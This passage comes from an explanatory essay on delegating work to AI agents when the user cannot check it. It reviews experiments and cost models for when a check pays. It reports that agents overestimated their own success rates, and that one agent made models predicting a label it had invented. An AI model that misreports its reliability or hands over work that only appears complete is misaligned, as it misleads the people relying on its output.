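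Spinellis advises against delegating to agents any irreversible financial transactions or important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess. The shop owner can follow the first rule by spending a few minutes a week making those transactions herself, but the second would prevent her from delegating most of her bookkeeping and her tax return.

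## Do the people least able to check gain the most?

One argument for delegating work that you can't check is that the people least able to check it may also gain the most from delegating it. If the bicycle shop owner delegated only work she could assess, she would prepare her own tax return and have no booking site. She can't pay an accountant or a web developer for every task, so without an agent she would often do the work worse or not at all.

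### The argument from greatest benefit

The gain per task should be largest for the users least able to check the result. An expert who delegates a task to an AI saves time on work she could have done herself, while someone who lacks the expertise and can't afford to hire an expert gets work he would otherwise go without. Getting the work done at all is usually worth more than getting it done sooner.

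Suppose an AI cuts the time a lawyer needs to draft a complaint from four hours to one. At $300 an hour, she saves $900. The shop owner lost $6,000 of stock when the pipe burst and would drop the matter if she had to write the complaint alone. If an AI draft gives her a 30 percent chance of recovering the money, the draft is worth $1,800 to her, ignoring court fees and the risk of paying the landlord's costs.

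That result depends on what she would have done without the AI. If she would have filled in a standard court form and had a 25 percent chance of winning, the AI raises her chance by five percentage points. That is worth $300, less than the lawyer saves.

Many people in the United States go without legal help. Unlike people accused of a crime, people in civil cases generally have no right to a free lawyer if they can't afford one, even when they could lose their home (Legal Services Corporation, 2022). The corporation, which funds civil legal aid, commissioned a survey of about 5,000 adults for *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). Of the low-income people who had not sought legal help for at least one problem, 46 percent gave cost as a reason. Overall, 53 percent of low-income Americans doubted they could find a lawyer they could afford.

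The Legal Services Corporation found that low-income Americans received no legal help or too little for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. According to *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a summary of the findings by the legal aid organisation PSLS, 74 percent of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in the past year, and 39 percent had five or more. The corporation has a reason to stress the need for legal aid, but the figures still describe a very large group for whom hiring a lawyer is not a realistic alternative to using an AI.

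Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI as an 'exoskeleton'*, similarly argue that workers with AI could do nearly expert work in fields such as marketing or legal services. They say this would help small businesses, which often can't find or afford specialists, compete with large ones. They concede that someone with some expertise still has to validate the AI's output, but a firm without specialists has nobody to do this.

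The argument requires only that AI work be better than what the user would otherwise have had, not that it be as good as an expert's. Several experiments have measured the difference between what people produce with and without AI.

### Less skilled workers in the same occupation

Most of the early supporting evidence comes from studies of people who already worked in the field. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer service agents who received suggestions from an AI, and Noy and Zhang studied writing tasks. According to *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), both found that AI helped weaker performers more and so narrowed the gap to stronger ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Gruber and colleagues in which AI support for health insurance brokers improved the plans that retirees chose by $278 on average and made the brokers'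 performance more even.

One would expect this if the AI works at about the level of a good employee, because a beginner who follows it then improves a lot and a good employee learns little from it. But a new customer service agent can check the AI's suggestions better than an outsider could, since she has presumably had some training and the customer will often tell her within minutes whether the suggestion solved the problem.

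Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found a different result among small businesses in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. They did not detect an average effect on revenue and profit. In subgroups, businesses that had been doing well at the start gained just over 15 percent, while those that had been doing badly ended up about 8 percent worse off.

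Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to how the owners chose among the suggestions and carried them out. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), they write that weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgment to filter it out. In an invented example, the AI suggests cutting prices and advertising more. If the lower price would be below cost, an owner who knows her margins can see that, but one who doesn't may cut the price and sell more at a loss.

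The subgroup results are less certain than a result for the whole sample, and the AI in this experiment gave business advice, whereas an agent would act. But the experiment measured how the businesses did after people used the advice, while most other experiments graded a piece of work. It suggests that people who can't judge an AI's output may be worse off for using it, even when the same output benefits others.

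### Knowing one's own ability

Caplin and colleagues tested whether it also matters how well people know their own limits. They showed 732 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. Two thirds of the participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs.

For each participant, they measured accuracy without the AI and calibration, which is how closely average confidence matches accuracy. Someone who is 75 percent confident on average is perfectly calibrated if they are right 75 percent of the time, and overconfident by 15 points if they are right 60 percent of the time.

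The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 percent in the group that never saw it. Taking both traits into account, the estimated gain in percentage points was

gain = 6.16 − 2.16a + 1.35c,

where a is how many standard deviations a person is above the average in accuracy, and c is the same for calibration. Someone one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above in calibration gains about 9.7 points. With equally low accuracy but poor calibration, the gain falls to 7.0 points. An accurate, well-calibrated person gains 5.4 points, and an accurate but poorly calibrated one gains 2.7.

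In this task, weak participants gained more than strong ones even if they misjudged their own ability, which supports the argument from greatest benefit. But misjudging themselves reduced their gain, and weak participants were among the worst at judging their own ability. Without the AI, 79.5 percent of people were overconfident. Caplin and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34 percent, and would have reduced it by 61 percent if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

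The AI was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone. As a result, 68 percent of those who used it would have done better by copying its answers. Overconfident participants lost more by overruling the AI when it was right, while underconfident ones lost more by following it when it was wrong.

This is a weak case for not checking at all, because the participants had information that the shop owner lacks. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best, and it gave a reliable probability with every photograph. An agent's report that the booking site is ready includes no comparable information. Each photograph also counted equally, so no mistake was worse than another.

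In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), a co-author of the photograph study, looked for the same pattern among experts. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones improved more, and among equally accurate ones, the better-calibrated improved more. But the average improvement was tiny, from 90.09 to 90.61 percent. Both patterns are correlations, and neither was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists.

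### Consultants doing data science

The people in these studies mostly did work they already knew how to do, or that anyone can attempt. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment that instead gave business consultants data science tasks. It took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in spring 2024. Half of the consultants received ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and a short training in using it for technical problems. The others received training in Google and websites that programmers consult. The analysis covers 487 people, who had up to 90 minutes for each of two tasks. Forty-four of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI as a benchmark.

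Wiles and colleagues designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if a consultant simply handed them over. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group's average was below the data scientists' and how much ChatGPT added for people with different levels of programming experience.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain, never coded | Gain, competent coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
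| Coding | 63 below | 14 below | 55 | 51 |
| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 31 | 16 |
| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 9 (could be chance) | 27 |

In the coding task, participants had to clean and combine two files of customer and order data, then name the five customers with the highest average cost. They received detailed instructions, so the task mainly tested whether they could produce working code. The 49-point gain was the largest in the experiment, and people who had never coded gained at least as much as competent coders.

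However, the score measures the share of the ten necessary steps that a person got right. Only five of the 167 ChatGPT users who handed in this task found the right five customers, and nobody in the other group did. Time was short and the standard was strict, so many data scientists may have failed too. But getting nine steps right is of little use to a manager who wants to send those five customers a gift if the names are wrong.

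ChatGPT users still did worst on the steps that dealt with missing and duplicate entries, where they remained roughly 20 points short, compared with less than 10 on the other steps. Such mistakes are easy to overlook because a program can count the same order twice and still run without an error message.

### Checking statistics made by AI

The statistics task is especially relevant because participants had to check the kind of work an AI produces. They had to find the mistakes in a plan for predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage. They also answered questions about charts and probabilities. They were told not to paste the questions into ChatGPT.

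On finding errors, the consultants without ChatGPT scored 42 points below the benchmark. Those with ChatGPT scored 39 points higher than those without it, nearly closing the gap. ChatGPT added 19 points on the questions about charts and 7 on probability. Outsiders can therefore find errors in technical work with an AI's help. GPT-4 Turbo graded the free-text answers and may have favoured those written with a related model, although a data scientist had validated the grading.

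The consultants also knew that there were errors to find. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did not know whether there were any, and they fixed fewer than half of the errors that the automatic checks had missed. The shop owner is more like the programmers. She could probably find a serious fault in her site with an agent's help if somebody told her it had one, but without that warning she may never ask the agent to look.

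### A task without instructions

In the prediction task, consultants received the results of international football matches and had to choose their own method for working out how predictable each match had been. There was no single correct answer, so Wiles and colleagues scored the consultants' answers by how close they came to any of the data scientists' answers.

ChatGPT users did better on average but remained far behind the data scientists. People who had never coded gained 9 points, which could be chance, while competent coders gained 27. The experiment was too small to establish that these gains really differed, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if the people least able to check gained the most. It appeared in the task that left most of the decisions to the user.

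### What the consultants learned

If using AI taught people the subject, they would gradually become able to check its work. After the tasks, everyone answered five questions about programming, probability and machine learning without ChatGPT. The group that had used it for the tasks did no better than the group that hadn't. A few hours may be too short to learn much, so people who use AI for months might get different results.

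The consultants who had used ChatGPT also became worse at judging what it could do. Wiles and colleagues asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to answer seven questions correctly. GPT-4 almost always got four of them wrong, including one that asked for the best next move in a game of tic-tac-toe. The ChatGPT users estimated its chance of success on those four questions to be 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did.

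Caplin and colleagues found that people benefit more when they know their own limits. An outsider also needs a different skill, knowing the AI's limits, to decide when to ask for help. In this experiment, a few hours of fairly successful use made people worse at judging those limits. People who were overconfident about GPT-4 at the start still improved their scores by using it, so overconfidence did little harm on these tasks.

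Several of the researchers worked for BCG or OpenAI, and both companies benefit when people believe that AI lets workers take on new kinds of work. BCG's think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, says the experiment answers whether AI can do this with an "unequivocal yes", but warns that employees may lack the knowledge to check their work.

### Programmers writing marketing articles

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters how far an outsider's occupation is from the task. The experiment took place in 2024 at IG, a British online trading company that publishes articles about investing on its website. Twelve web analysts, who write such articles as part of their job, took part along with 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists such as programmers and data scientists. Participants planned an article and then wrote it,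 some with the company's AI tools and some without.

*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that all three groups planned about equally well with AI. On a scale of one to five, the web analysts averaged 4.12, the marketing specialists 4.18 and the technology specialists 4.05. In writing, the marketing specialists (3.92) nearly matched the analysts (3.96), but the technology specialists scored only 3.42. AI also cut average planning time from 63 to 23 minutes and average writing time from 87 to 22 minutes.

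The groups were small, particularly the web analysts, so the exact scores are uncertain. Interviews help explain the difference. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that technology specialists often made the AI's text worse when they edited it. The specialists shortened articles below the length that search engines favour and cut lines inviting the reader to do something, such as open an account. One data scientist said he had added "random stuff" to make his article sound more like marketing.

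These participants reviewed the AI's work, but they judged it by the standards of technical documentation. Outsiders can do harm by checking work when they don't know what a good result looks like. The shop owner might make the same mistake if a security setting required her customers to log in before booking and she told the agent to remove the login because it was inconvenient.

Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the work publication Charter that people in an unfamiliar field can perhaps catch something blatantly wrong but generally can't improve the AI's output. If so, the technology specialists might have scored higher by handing in the AI's text unchanged. Comparing their articles with the unedited drafts would settle this.

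A grade of 3.42 is also a decent result for someone who had never written such an article and spent 22 minutes on it. IG has analysts who do better, so it loses quality by giving the job to a programmer. A small company with no web analyst would otherwise have no article, so the argument from greatest benefit still holds there.

### Delegating investments

In the IG and BCG experiments, outsiders came closest to experts where the work followed a template or a set of instructions. *Experts, Novices, and AI* (Zhao and Gao, 2025) suggests that the uncertainty of the task matters too. It compared experts and novices who managed an investment portfolio and could delegate decisions to an AI. Novices benefited more from delegating when uncertainty was low. In uncertain conditions, they could lose more because they delegated badly, while experts did better.

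Expertise made people delegate less effectively in the predictable conditions. Similarly, many people in the photograph experiment lost accuracy by overruling an AI that was better than they were. In uncertain conditions, someone has to decide whether the AI's usual approach still applies, and a novice has little basis for deciding.

The experiments support part of the argument. People with the least skill often gain the most when the task has clear instructions and the AI is good at it. But in some experiments where the user has to choose a method, select from the AI's suggestions or revise its text, the least skilled people gain less than others or even lose.

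### Gains that the user cannot see

Researchers could see most of these gains because someone who knew the right answer graded the work. They could tell that an average consultant with ChatGPT had come close to matching a data scientist, but individual consultants could not tell whether they were among the five who had found the right customers.

This reduces what the work is worth to him. Suppose an agent finds the right five customers 80 percent of the time, and that a right list is worth $1,000 while a wrong one costs $1,000. A data scientist who can recognise the wrong lists throws them away and makes an average of $800 for each list the agent produces. The consultant uses all of them and makes $600. He may still gain more than the data scientist if she could have made the list anyway, but he gains less than one would expect from the quality of the agent's good lists.

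Graders can overrate AI work too, if they judge it by how well it reads. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an earlier experiment in which 758 BCG consultants did tasks in their own field, some with GPT-4 and some without. The researchers gave one group a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Of the consultants in that group, 84 percent solved it without AI, compared with 71 percent with GPT-4 and 60 percent with both GPT-4 and training in how to write instructions for it.

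Yet the answers written with AI scored higher for coherence, averaging 7.33 for the trained group and 6.90 for the untrained group, compared with 5.86 for people without AI. A researcher who measured only coherence would have concluded that the AI helped and that training added to the benefit. The participants were experienced consultants doing familiar work, and an outsider would have been even less likely to notice that a coherent answer was wrong.

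### Rare losses

An average score also hides rare but expensive mistakes, because work can't score below zero however much damage it would do. If an agent builds 100 booking sites, an expert might give 99 of them 80 points out of 100 and the last one zero because it exposes its customers' data. The average would be 79.2, almost the same as if every site had scored 80. But if that leak costs the site's owner $30,000, the average loss is $300 per site, which could be more than many of the sites are worth.

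An experiment may not include such a mistake. In the data science experiment, 260 of the consultants used ChatGPT. If one piece of work in 500 contained a disastrous error, the chance of finding even one among 260 pieces would be only 41 percent. The consultants also never put their work into use, so nobody lost money or data through an error that the graders missed.

Experts and people working without AI also make rare, serious mistakes. The experiments don't show whether outsiders with AI make them more often, so average scores alone can't show whether the people who check least gain the most.

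### The alternative to AI

The argument assumes that outsiders would otherwise leave the work undone, but the control groups in these experiments did the work themselves. The consultants without ChatGPT had a search engine and a lesson in how to use it. This comparison probably understates the gain for someone who would have given up, and overstates it for someone who would have asked a knowledgeable friend or bought a ready-made product.

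In medicine, the alternative to using a chatbot turned out to be quite good. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people without a chatbot did at least as well as those with one. A user without medical training can still use a health service's website that doctors have already checked.

The legal figures have a similar weakness. The 92 percent figure measures how often people lack adequate help, but an AI draft isn't necessarily adequate. AI may well have led some people to file cases they otherwise wouldn't have, but the complaints that looked most like AI writing also failed early more often. Someone who loses such a case has had a hearing but may have to pay the landlord's costs.

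Some unmet legal need fits the argument well. A tenant who doesn't understand a letter about an eviction could ask an AI to explain it and list the deadlines. She can check the list against the letter and still call a legal aid office about the rest. She gets an explanation she didn't have before, and reading it doesn't commit her to anything.

### Newer models

The business adviser in Kenya and both BCG experiments used GPT-4, and the experiment at IG dates from 2024. Current agents are far more capable. Many could probably clean the two customer files without help, so more than five people might hand in the right answer if that experiment were repeated today.

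Better agents should raise the average gain for outsiders because they leave fewer steps for the user to get wrong. They could also have prevented some of the damage at IG, where the writers' own edits harmed the weakest articles. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit they found to move as AI improves. But a better agent's remaining errors may be harder for an outsider to recognise.

In the closest recent counterpart to the data science experiment, Ma and colleagues had designers and other professionals use an agent to predict which employees would leave. Most of the working models only predicted a label that the agent had made up. Scoring these notebooks by completed steps might have shown a large gain for the outsiders, but the predictions would not have helped anyone decide which employees to keep.

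That experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much the agent helped or hurt. Martin's study and the 2026 article on the Kenyan businesses are recent too, but both rely on data from older systems. A better test would give current agents to people working outside their own field, let them use the work, and compare their gains and losses over a year with those of similar people who had no agent. The experiment in Kenya came closest to this, and the businesses that most needed good advice did worse with the AI.

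## When does it pay to delegate without checking?

The shop owner can't wait for better experiments, because she has to decide about each job as it comes up. She can do without the work, use the agent's result unchecked, pay someone to check it, or hire a professional for the whole job. With a few numbers, she could work out which option is worth the most to her on average, but she has to guess some of the numbers.

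### The value of a check

Let p be the chance that the agent's work is right, B the benefit if it is, and L the loss if she uses work that is wrong. On average, unchecked delegation is then worth

pB − (1 − p)L.

Let p be the probability that the agent's work is correct, B the benefit of correct work, and L the loss from a mistake. If not having the work done is worth zero, delegating without checking is better than not delegating when p is greater than L/(B + L). That means p must be above 50 percent if the loss equals the benefit, and above about 91 percent if the loss is ten times the benefit.

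Now suppose a check costs c and catches an error with chance d. If it finds one, she drops the work and is out only the price of the check. Checking then changes the value of delegation by

(1 − p)dL − c.

This is the chance that the work is wrong and the check reveals it, times the loss she avoids, minus what the check costs.

Two invented examples from her dispute with the landlord are a demand letter, which asks the landlord to pay before anyone goes to court, and a court filing. For each job, correct work is worth $2,000 to her. A lawyer would charge $1,800 to do the whole job or $300 to check an AI draft, and the check would catch 90 percent of errors. A mistake in the letter might cost her $500. A mistake in the filing could cost her $20,000 because she might have to pay the landlord's legal fees.

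| | Demand letter | Court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the draft is right | 80% | 90% |
| Loss from a mistake | $500 | $20,000 |
| Value of unchecked delegation | $1,500 | −$200 |
| Value of delegation with a check | $1,290 | $1,300 |
| Value of hiring the lawyer for everything | $200 | $200 |

For the letter, unchecked delegation is worth 0.8 × $2,000 − 0.2 × $500 = $1,500. A check would save her 0.2 × 0.9 × $500 = $90 on average but cost $300, so she should send the letter unchecked. For the filing, unchecked delegation is worth 0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = −$200, which is worse than doing nothing. A check would save her $1,800 on average, which makes delegation worthwhile.

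She should therefore check the filing and not the letter, even though the agent is more likely to get the filing right. Hiring the lawyer for everything is a poor choice in both cases because the fee takes up most of the benefit, even if we generously assume he never makes a mistake. If he charged only $600, hiring him would be worth $1,400, which is more than a checked AI filing but less than an unchecked AI letter.

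### When the work is almost certainly right or wrong

Medicine has had a similar rule for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats without further testing above the upper one. A test is worth its cost and risks only between the two thresholds, where its result could change what the doctor does.

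*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) applies the same reasoning to readers of research papers, who can ignore, verify or trust each paper. Its formula for an imperfect check is the same as the one above. If we leave aside the lawyer's full service, checking is worthwhile only if p is between about 17 and 33 percent for the demand letter, or between about 58 and 98 percent for the court filing. Below these ranges she should drop the job, and above them she should use the draft as it is.

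A check that costs more than dBL/(B + L) is not worthwhile at any p. That limit is $360 for the letter and about $1,640 for the filing.

Kuhle expects readers to check less as AI makes writing easier, because more papers then compete for the same limited attention. Readers stop reading authors with a low reputation and stop checking those with a high one. Something similar could happen to the shop owner if many people bring AI drafts to the same few lawyers. If checking her filing cost $1,000 instead of $300, it would be worth the money only if p were between 75 and 94 percent. Kuhle also shows that the trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

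A delegator can check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) had language models decide whether to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In one of these, a test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models ran it anyway.

People may tend to check too little. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied an AI system for literature reviews and found that participants who expected to save more time were also more willing to accept unverified output, though the correlation was modest (0.30). Saving time is a good reason to skip a check, but it has to be weighed against the loss the check might prevent.

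### Guessing how reliable the agent is

The shop owner doesn't know p, and how much this matters depends mostly on L. Overestimating p by one percentage point makes unchecked delegation look $25 better than it is for the demand letter and $220 better for the court filing. If the agent gets only half of such letters right instead of 80 percent, sending one unchecked is still worth $750. But if it gets 70 percent of filings right instead of 90 percent, an unchecked filing is worth −$4,600.

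A check makes her guess about p less important. A checked filing would still be worth $500 if p were 70 percent.

She could estimate p by having a lawyer review several drafts, but this is practical only when a mistake is cheap. For the letter, she needs to know only that p is above 20 percent. If it were 20 percent or less, the chance of two sound letters in a row would be at most 4 percent, so two good reviews are fairly strong evidence. For the filing, p has to be above 91 percent. She would need 32 sound filings in a row for evidence of about the same strength, and at $300 each the reviews would cost $9,600.

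Her own experience is not a substitute for these reviews, because she may not recognise a mistake even after using the work.

She could ask the agent how likely it is to be right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent running on the same model then looked at each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

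| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Suppose that good work brings in $2,000 and a mistake costs $2,000, so delegating pays only if p is above 50 percent. A user who relied on the average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex would expect to gain $920 per task but would lose $600 on average. Delegating to Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 would also have looked worthwhile but lost her money.

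The estimates were also a poor guide to which solutions were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the agents rated the correct one higher 51 to 58 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Asking all three models did not solve the problem. For 87 percent of the tasks, they made the same prediction before starting about whether the work would succeed, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right.

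Asking the agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. In one task, a program was supposed to include a new identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85 percent chance of being correct. The agent that looked for bugs noticed that a later step would leave the identifier out and lowered the estimate to 25 percent, and the change did fail. Even with this instruction, the average estimates remained too high.

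Kaddour and colleagues used a hard benchmark and models that have since been replaced, but newer models have also been overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The best calibrated, GLM-5.2, overestimated them by 13 to 15 percentage points.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found such estimates more useful for ranking tasks than Kaddour and colleagues did, but likewise concluded that the estimates can't be read as probabilities without correction. Working out the correction requires a record of which jobs the agent got right, which the shop owner doesn't have.

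### Guessing what a mistake would cost

L is just as hard to estimate, because the user has to know what can go wrong. The shop owner may think the worst outcome of a bad demand letter is that the landlord ignores it. A lawyer would also consider whether the letter admits something that the landlord could use in court.

Suppose that one mistake in ten is of this kind and costs her $20,000, while the others cost $500. The average loss from a mistake is then $2,450. Sending the letter unchecked is worth $1,110 and having it checked is worth $1,251, so the check now pays. Her answer changed only because she learned about a risk she had not considered.

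People outside their own field probably tend to underestimate L for this reason. But if they have read about a few spectacular failures, they may overestimate it, and then arrange checks they don't need or go without work that would have helped them.

### Workers and employers

In a company, an employee often decides whether to check an AI's work, while the employer bears most of the loss if the work is wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, models this situation. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking (the paper calls this pure delegation), or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

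The user's choice depends on two abilities. Her execution efficiency determines how much effort she needs to do the task by hand, and her verification reliability determines how many errors she catches for a given amount of checking.

In the paper's default example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution that employs her gains 14 and loses 12. The worker counts all of her own effort against her payoff, but the institution counts only 30 percent of it.

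At an execution efficiency of 0.5, doing the task by hand takes the worker 2.5 units of effort. This leaves her with 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. If she delegates without checking, she saves the effort and gets 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. Similar calculations give the institution's results.

| Way of working | Success rate | Worth to worker | Worth to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
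| Unchecked delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegation with checking (verification reliability of 1) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who can't catch errors therefore gains by delegating without checking, while the institution loses. She isn't making a mistake, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the ten percentage points of success she gives up.

If the user's verification reliability is 1, her best choice is to check with moderate effort, which catches about 58 percent of the AI's errors. She then redoes the faulty work, so she succeeds more often than either she or the AI would alone, and both she and the institution gain. If her reliability is below about 0.18, checking isn't worth her effort. Between about 0.18 and 0.37, she checks, but not enough to make up for the institution's loss.

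### Abrupt switches

In this model, the worker delegates either everything or nothing. The benefit of delegating grows in proportion to the share she delegates, so if delegating a little of the work is worthwhile, delegating all of it is better. A small difference in ability can therefore determine whether she delegates all her work or does it all herself.

A worker who can't catch any errors does everything by hand if her execution efficiency is just above 0.72, and her work is worth about 7.1 to the institution. Just below 0.72, she delegates everything without checking, and that value drops to 4.9. Two colleagues who are almost equally fast could therefore produce work of very different quality. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the share of work delegated, the switch becomes more gradual, but the institution still loses.

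A more capable AI can trigger such a switch. Suppose a worker has an execution efficiency of 0.8 and a verification reliability of only 0.1. She gets 3.5 from working by hand and would get 3.1 from unchecked delegation, so she works by hand. If the AI's success rate then rises from 65 to 70 percent, unchecked delegation becomes worth 3.8 to her, and she switches. The institution's result falls from 7.2 to 6.2, because the AI's success rate is still below the 75 percent she achieved by hand.

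In this example, the institution is worse off only while the AI's success rate is between about 68 and 74 percent, and further improvement removes the loss. The problem therefore arises only when a worker is more accurate than the AI, which will be true of fewer tasks as agents improve.

Overestimating the AI has a similar effect. If the same worker believes the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time when the true rate is 65 percent, she delegates and gets 3.1 instead of 3.5, while the institution gets 4.9 instead of 7.2. An employer can counter this by rewarding checking, but only if it can observe how carefully people check.

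### One clinician's X-rays

Huang and colleagues showed how to apply the model to real data, using records of clinicians who had read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They worked through one clinician's results on 38 cases. A case counted as a success only if the answers on all 14 possible conditions matched the experts' labels.

Working alone, the clinician succeeded in 44.7 percent of cases and the AI in 36.8 percent. With the AI's predictions, the clinician succeeded in 39.5 percent. The researchers inferred from these figures that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. Under the model, this clinician should work without the AI.

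These results illustrate the method but are not evidence that the model is right. The three percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate that the clinician caught 9 percent of errors depends on a single case. The researchers also excluded cases in which the clinician overruled the AI when it was correct, because the model cannot represent them. They describe the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of the model.

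### Users who cannot redo the work

The worker in the model can always do the task herself, but the shop owner can't write a court filing or secure a database, so if she finds an error, she can't replace the work with her own. Under the model, checking would then be pointless for her, because an abandoned task counts as a failure, just like one with an undetected error. In reality, not filing a complaint is much better than filing one that costs her $20,000. The simple rule at the start of this section and Kuhle's model both fit her better because they count an abandoned task as zero.

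A check is worth less to the user than to the worker in the model, who can correct the mistakes it reveals. It only saves her from a loss, while the worker also gets the task done. This is why checking the demand letter didn't pay. The check would be worth having if the lawyer who found a mistake could also fix it for less than about $830, because the user would then have a letter she could send. She should therefore look for a checker who can also fix the work.

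Delegation is still more attractive to her than to a competent worker, because she can't fall back on doing the job by hand.

A better agent can give the lawyer a reason to stop checking, though not a reason to stop doing the job well herself. Suppose the agent gets 98 percent of court filings right. The $300 check is still worth buying, and only 0.2 percent of the filings are wrong without her noticing. If the agent improves to 98.5 percent, the check saves her $270 on average, which is less than it costs. Without it, 1.5 percent of the filings she uses are wrong, more than seven times as many as before. The average value to her still rises slightly, from $1,620 to $1,670, but the opponents and judges who have to deal with the wrong filings are worse off.

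### Losses to other people

The shop owner's calculation includes only her own losses. In another invented example, her booking site is worth $2,000 to her and has a 90 percent chance of being secure. If it isn't, a leak costs her $1,000 and her customers $30,000 in total. An engineer would check the site for $300 and catch 90 percent of faults.

| | Worth to owner | Worth to owner and customers together |
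|---|---|---|
| Unchecked site | $1,700 | −$1,300 |
| Checked site | $1,490 | $1,190 |

The check costs her more than it saves her, so she is better off skipping it. But skipping it turns a project that would be worthwhile for everyone taken together into a harmful one. She would have no financial reason to pay the engineer even if she could estimate every number perfectly.

If she cares about her customers or fears losing them, her L already includes part of their loss. But most of the people whose data leaks may never learn where it came from, so she can't count on their complaints to correct her decision. A full account would also include what customers gain from booking online.

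Court filings have the same problem. Brownfield's opponents recovered only a small part of what they said his unchecked motion had cost them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that companies that deploy agents weigh the cost of verification against the losses they would have to pay for themselves. When those losses approach zero, because the law is weak or the harm is spread thinly over many people, companies spend as little on verification as they can. The paper predicts that they will hire experts to check agents' work mainly where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare or finance.

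A check can also help people who don't pay for it. If the engineer finds that an agent tends to leave out access rules, everyone else who uses that agent could benefit from knowing. The shop owner pays the whole $300 but gets only her own share of the benefit. According to the paper, this is partly why companies spend too little on verification.

These are predictions from a theoretical model, not measurements. In the booking site example, the owner would choose to check if she had to bear just 8 percent of her customers' losses, because the check would then save her about $306 on average, enough to cover its price.

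## Should the cost of checking decide what is delegated?

The shop owner can only guess how reliable the agent is and how much harm a mistake would do, and her calculation leaves out most of what her customers could lose. Several writers would instead decide by how hard the result is to check. In its simplest form, their rule is to delegate work that is easy to check and keep the rest. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, suggests that an unreliable AI is acceptable when an answer is far easier to check than to find. For example, recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a proposed answer in a split second.

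### Rules that people use at work

In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a newsletter post from January 2026, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania bases the decision on three quantities. They are how long the user would need to do the task herself, how likely the AI is to produce acceptable work, and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate that work. Suppose she tries the AI once and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. If the task takes her H hours, the AI succeeds with probability P, and dealing with the AI takes A hours, she saves on average

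PH − A

hours. Delegation saves time if P is above A/H. For a one-hour task with half an hour of checking, the AI has to succeed more than half the time. For a ten-hour task that needs two hours of prompting and checking, 20 percent is enough.

Mollick applies the rule to GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI models with experienced professionals. The professionals needed seven hours per task on average, and experts needed about an hour to check the AI's version. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals 72 percent of the time. Mollick estimates that delegating would save three hours per task. If checking is the only time subtracted, the formula gives 0.72 × 7 − 1, or about four hours, so his estimate implies roughly another hour for writing the request. This example illustrates the rule but doesn't test it, because GDPval did not compare people who followed the rule with people who didn't.

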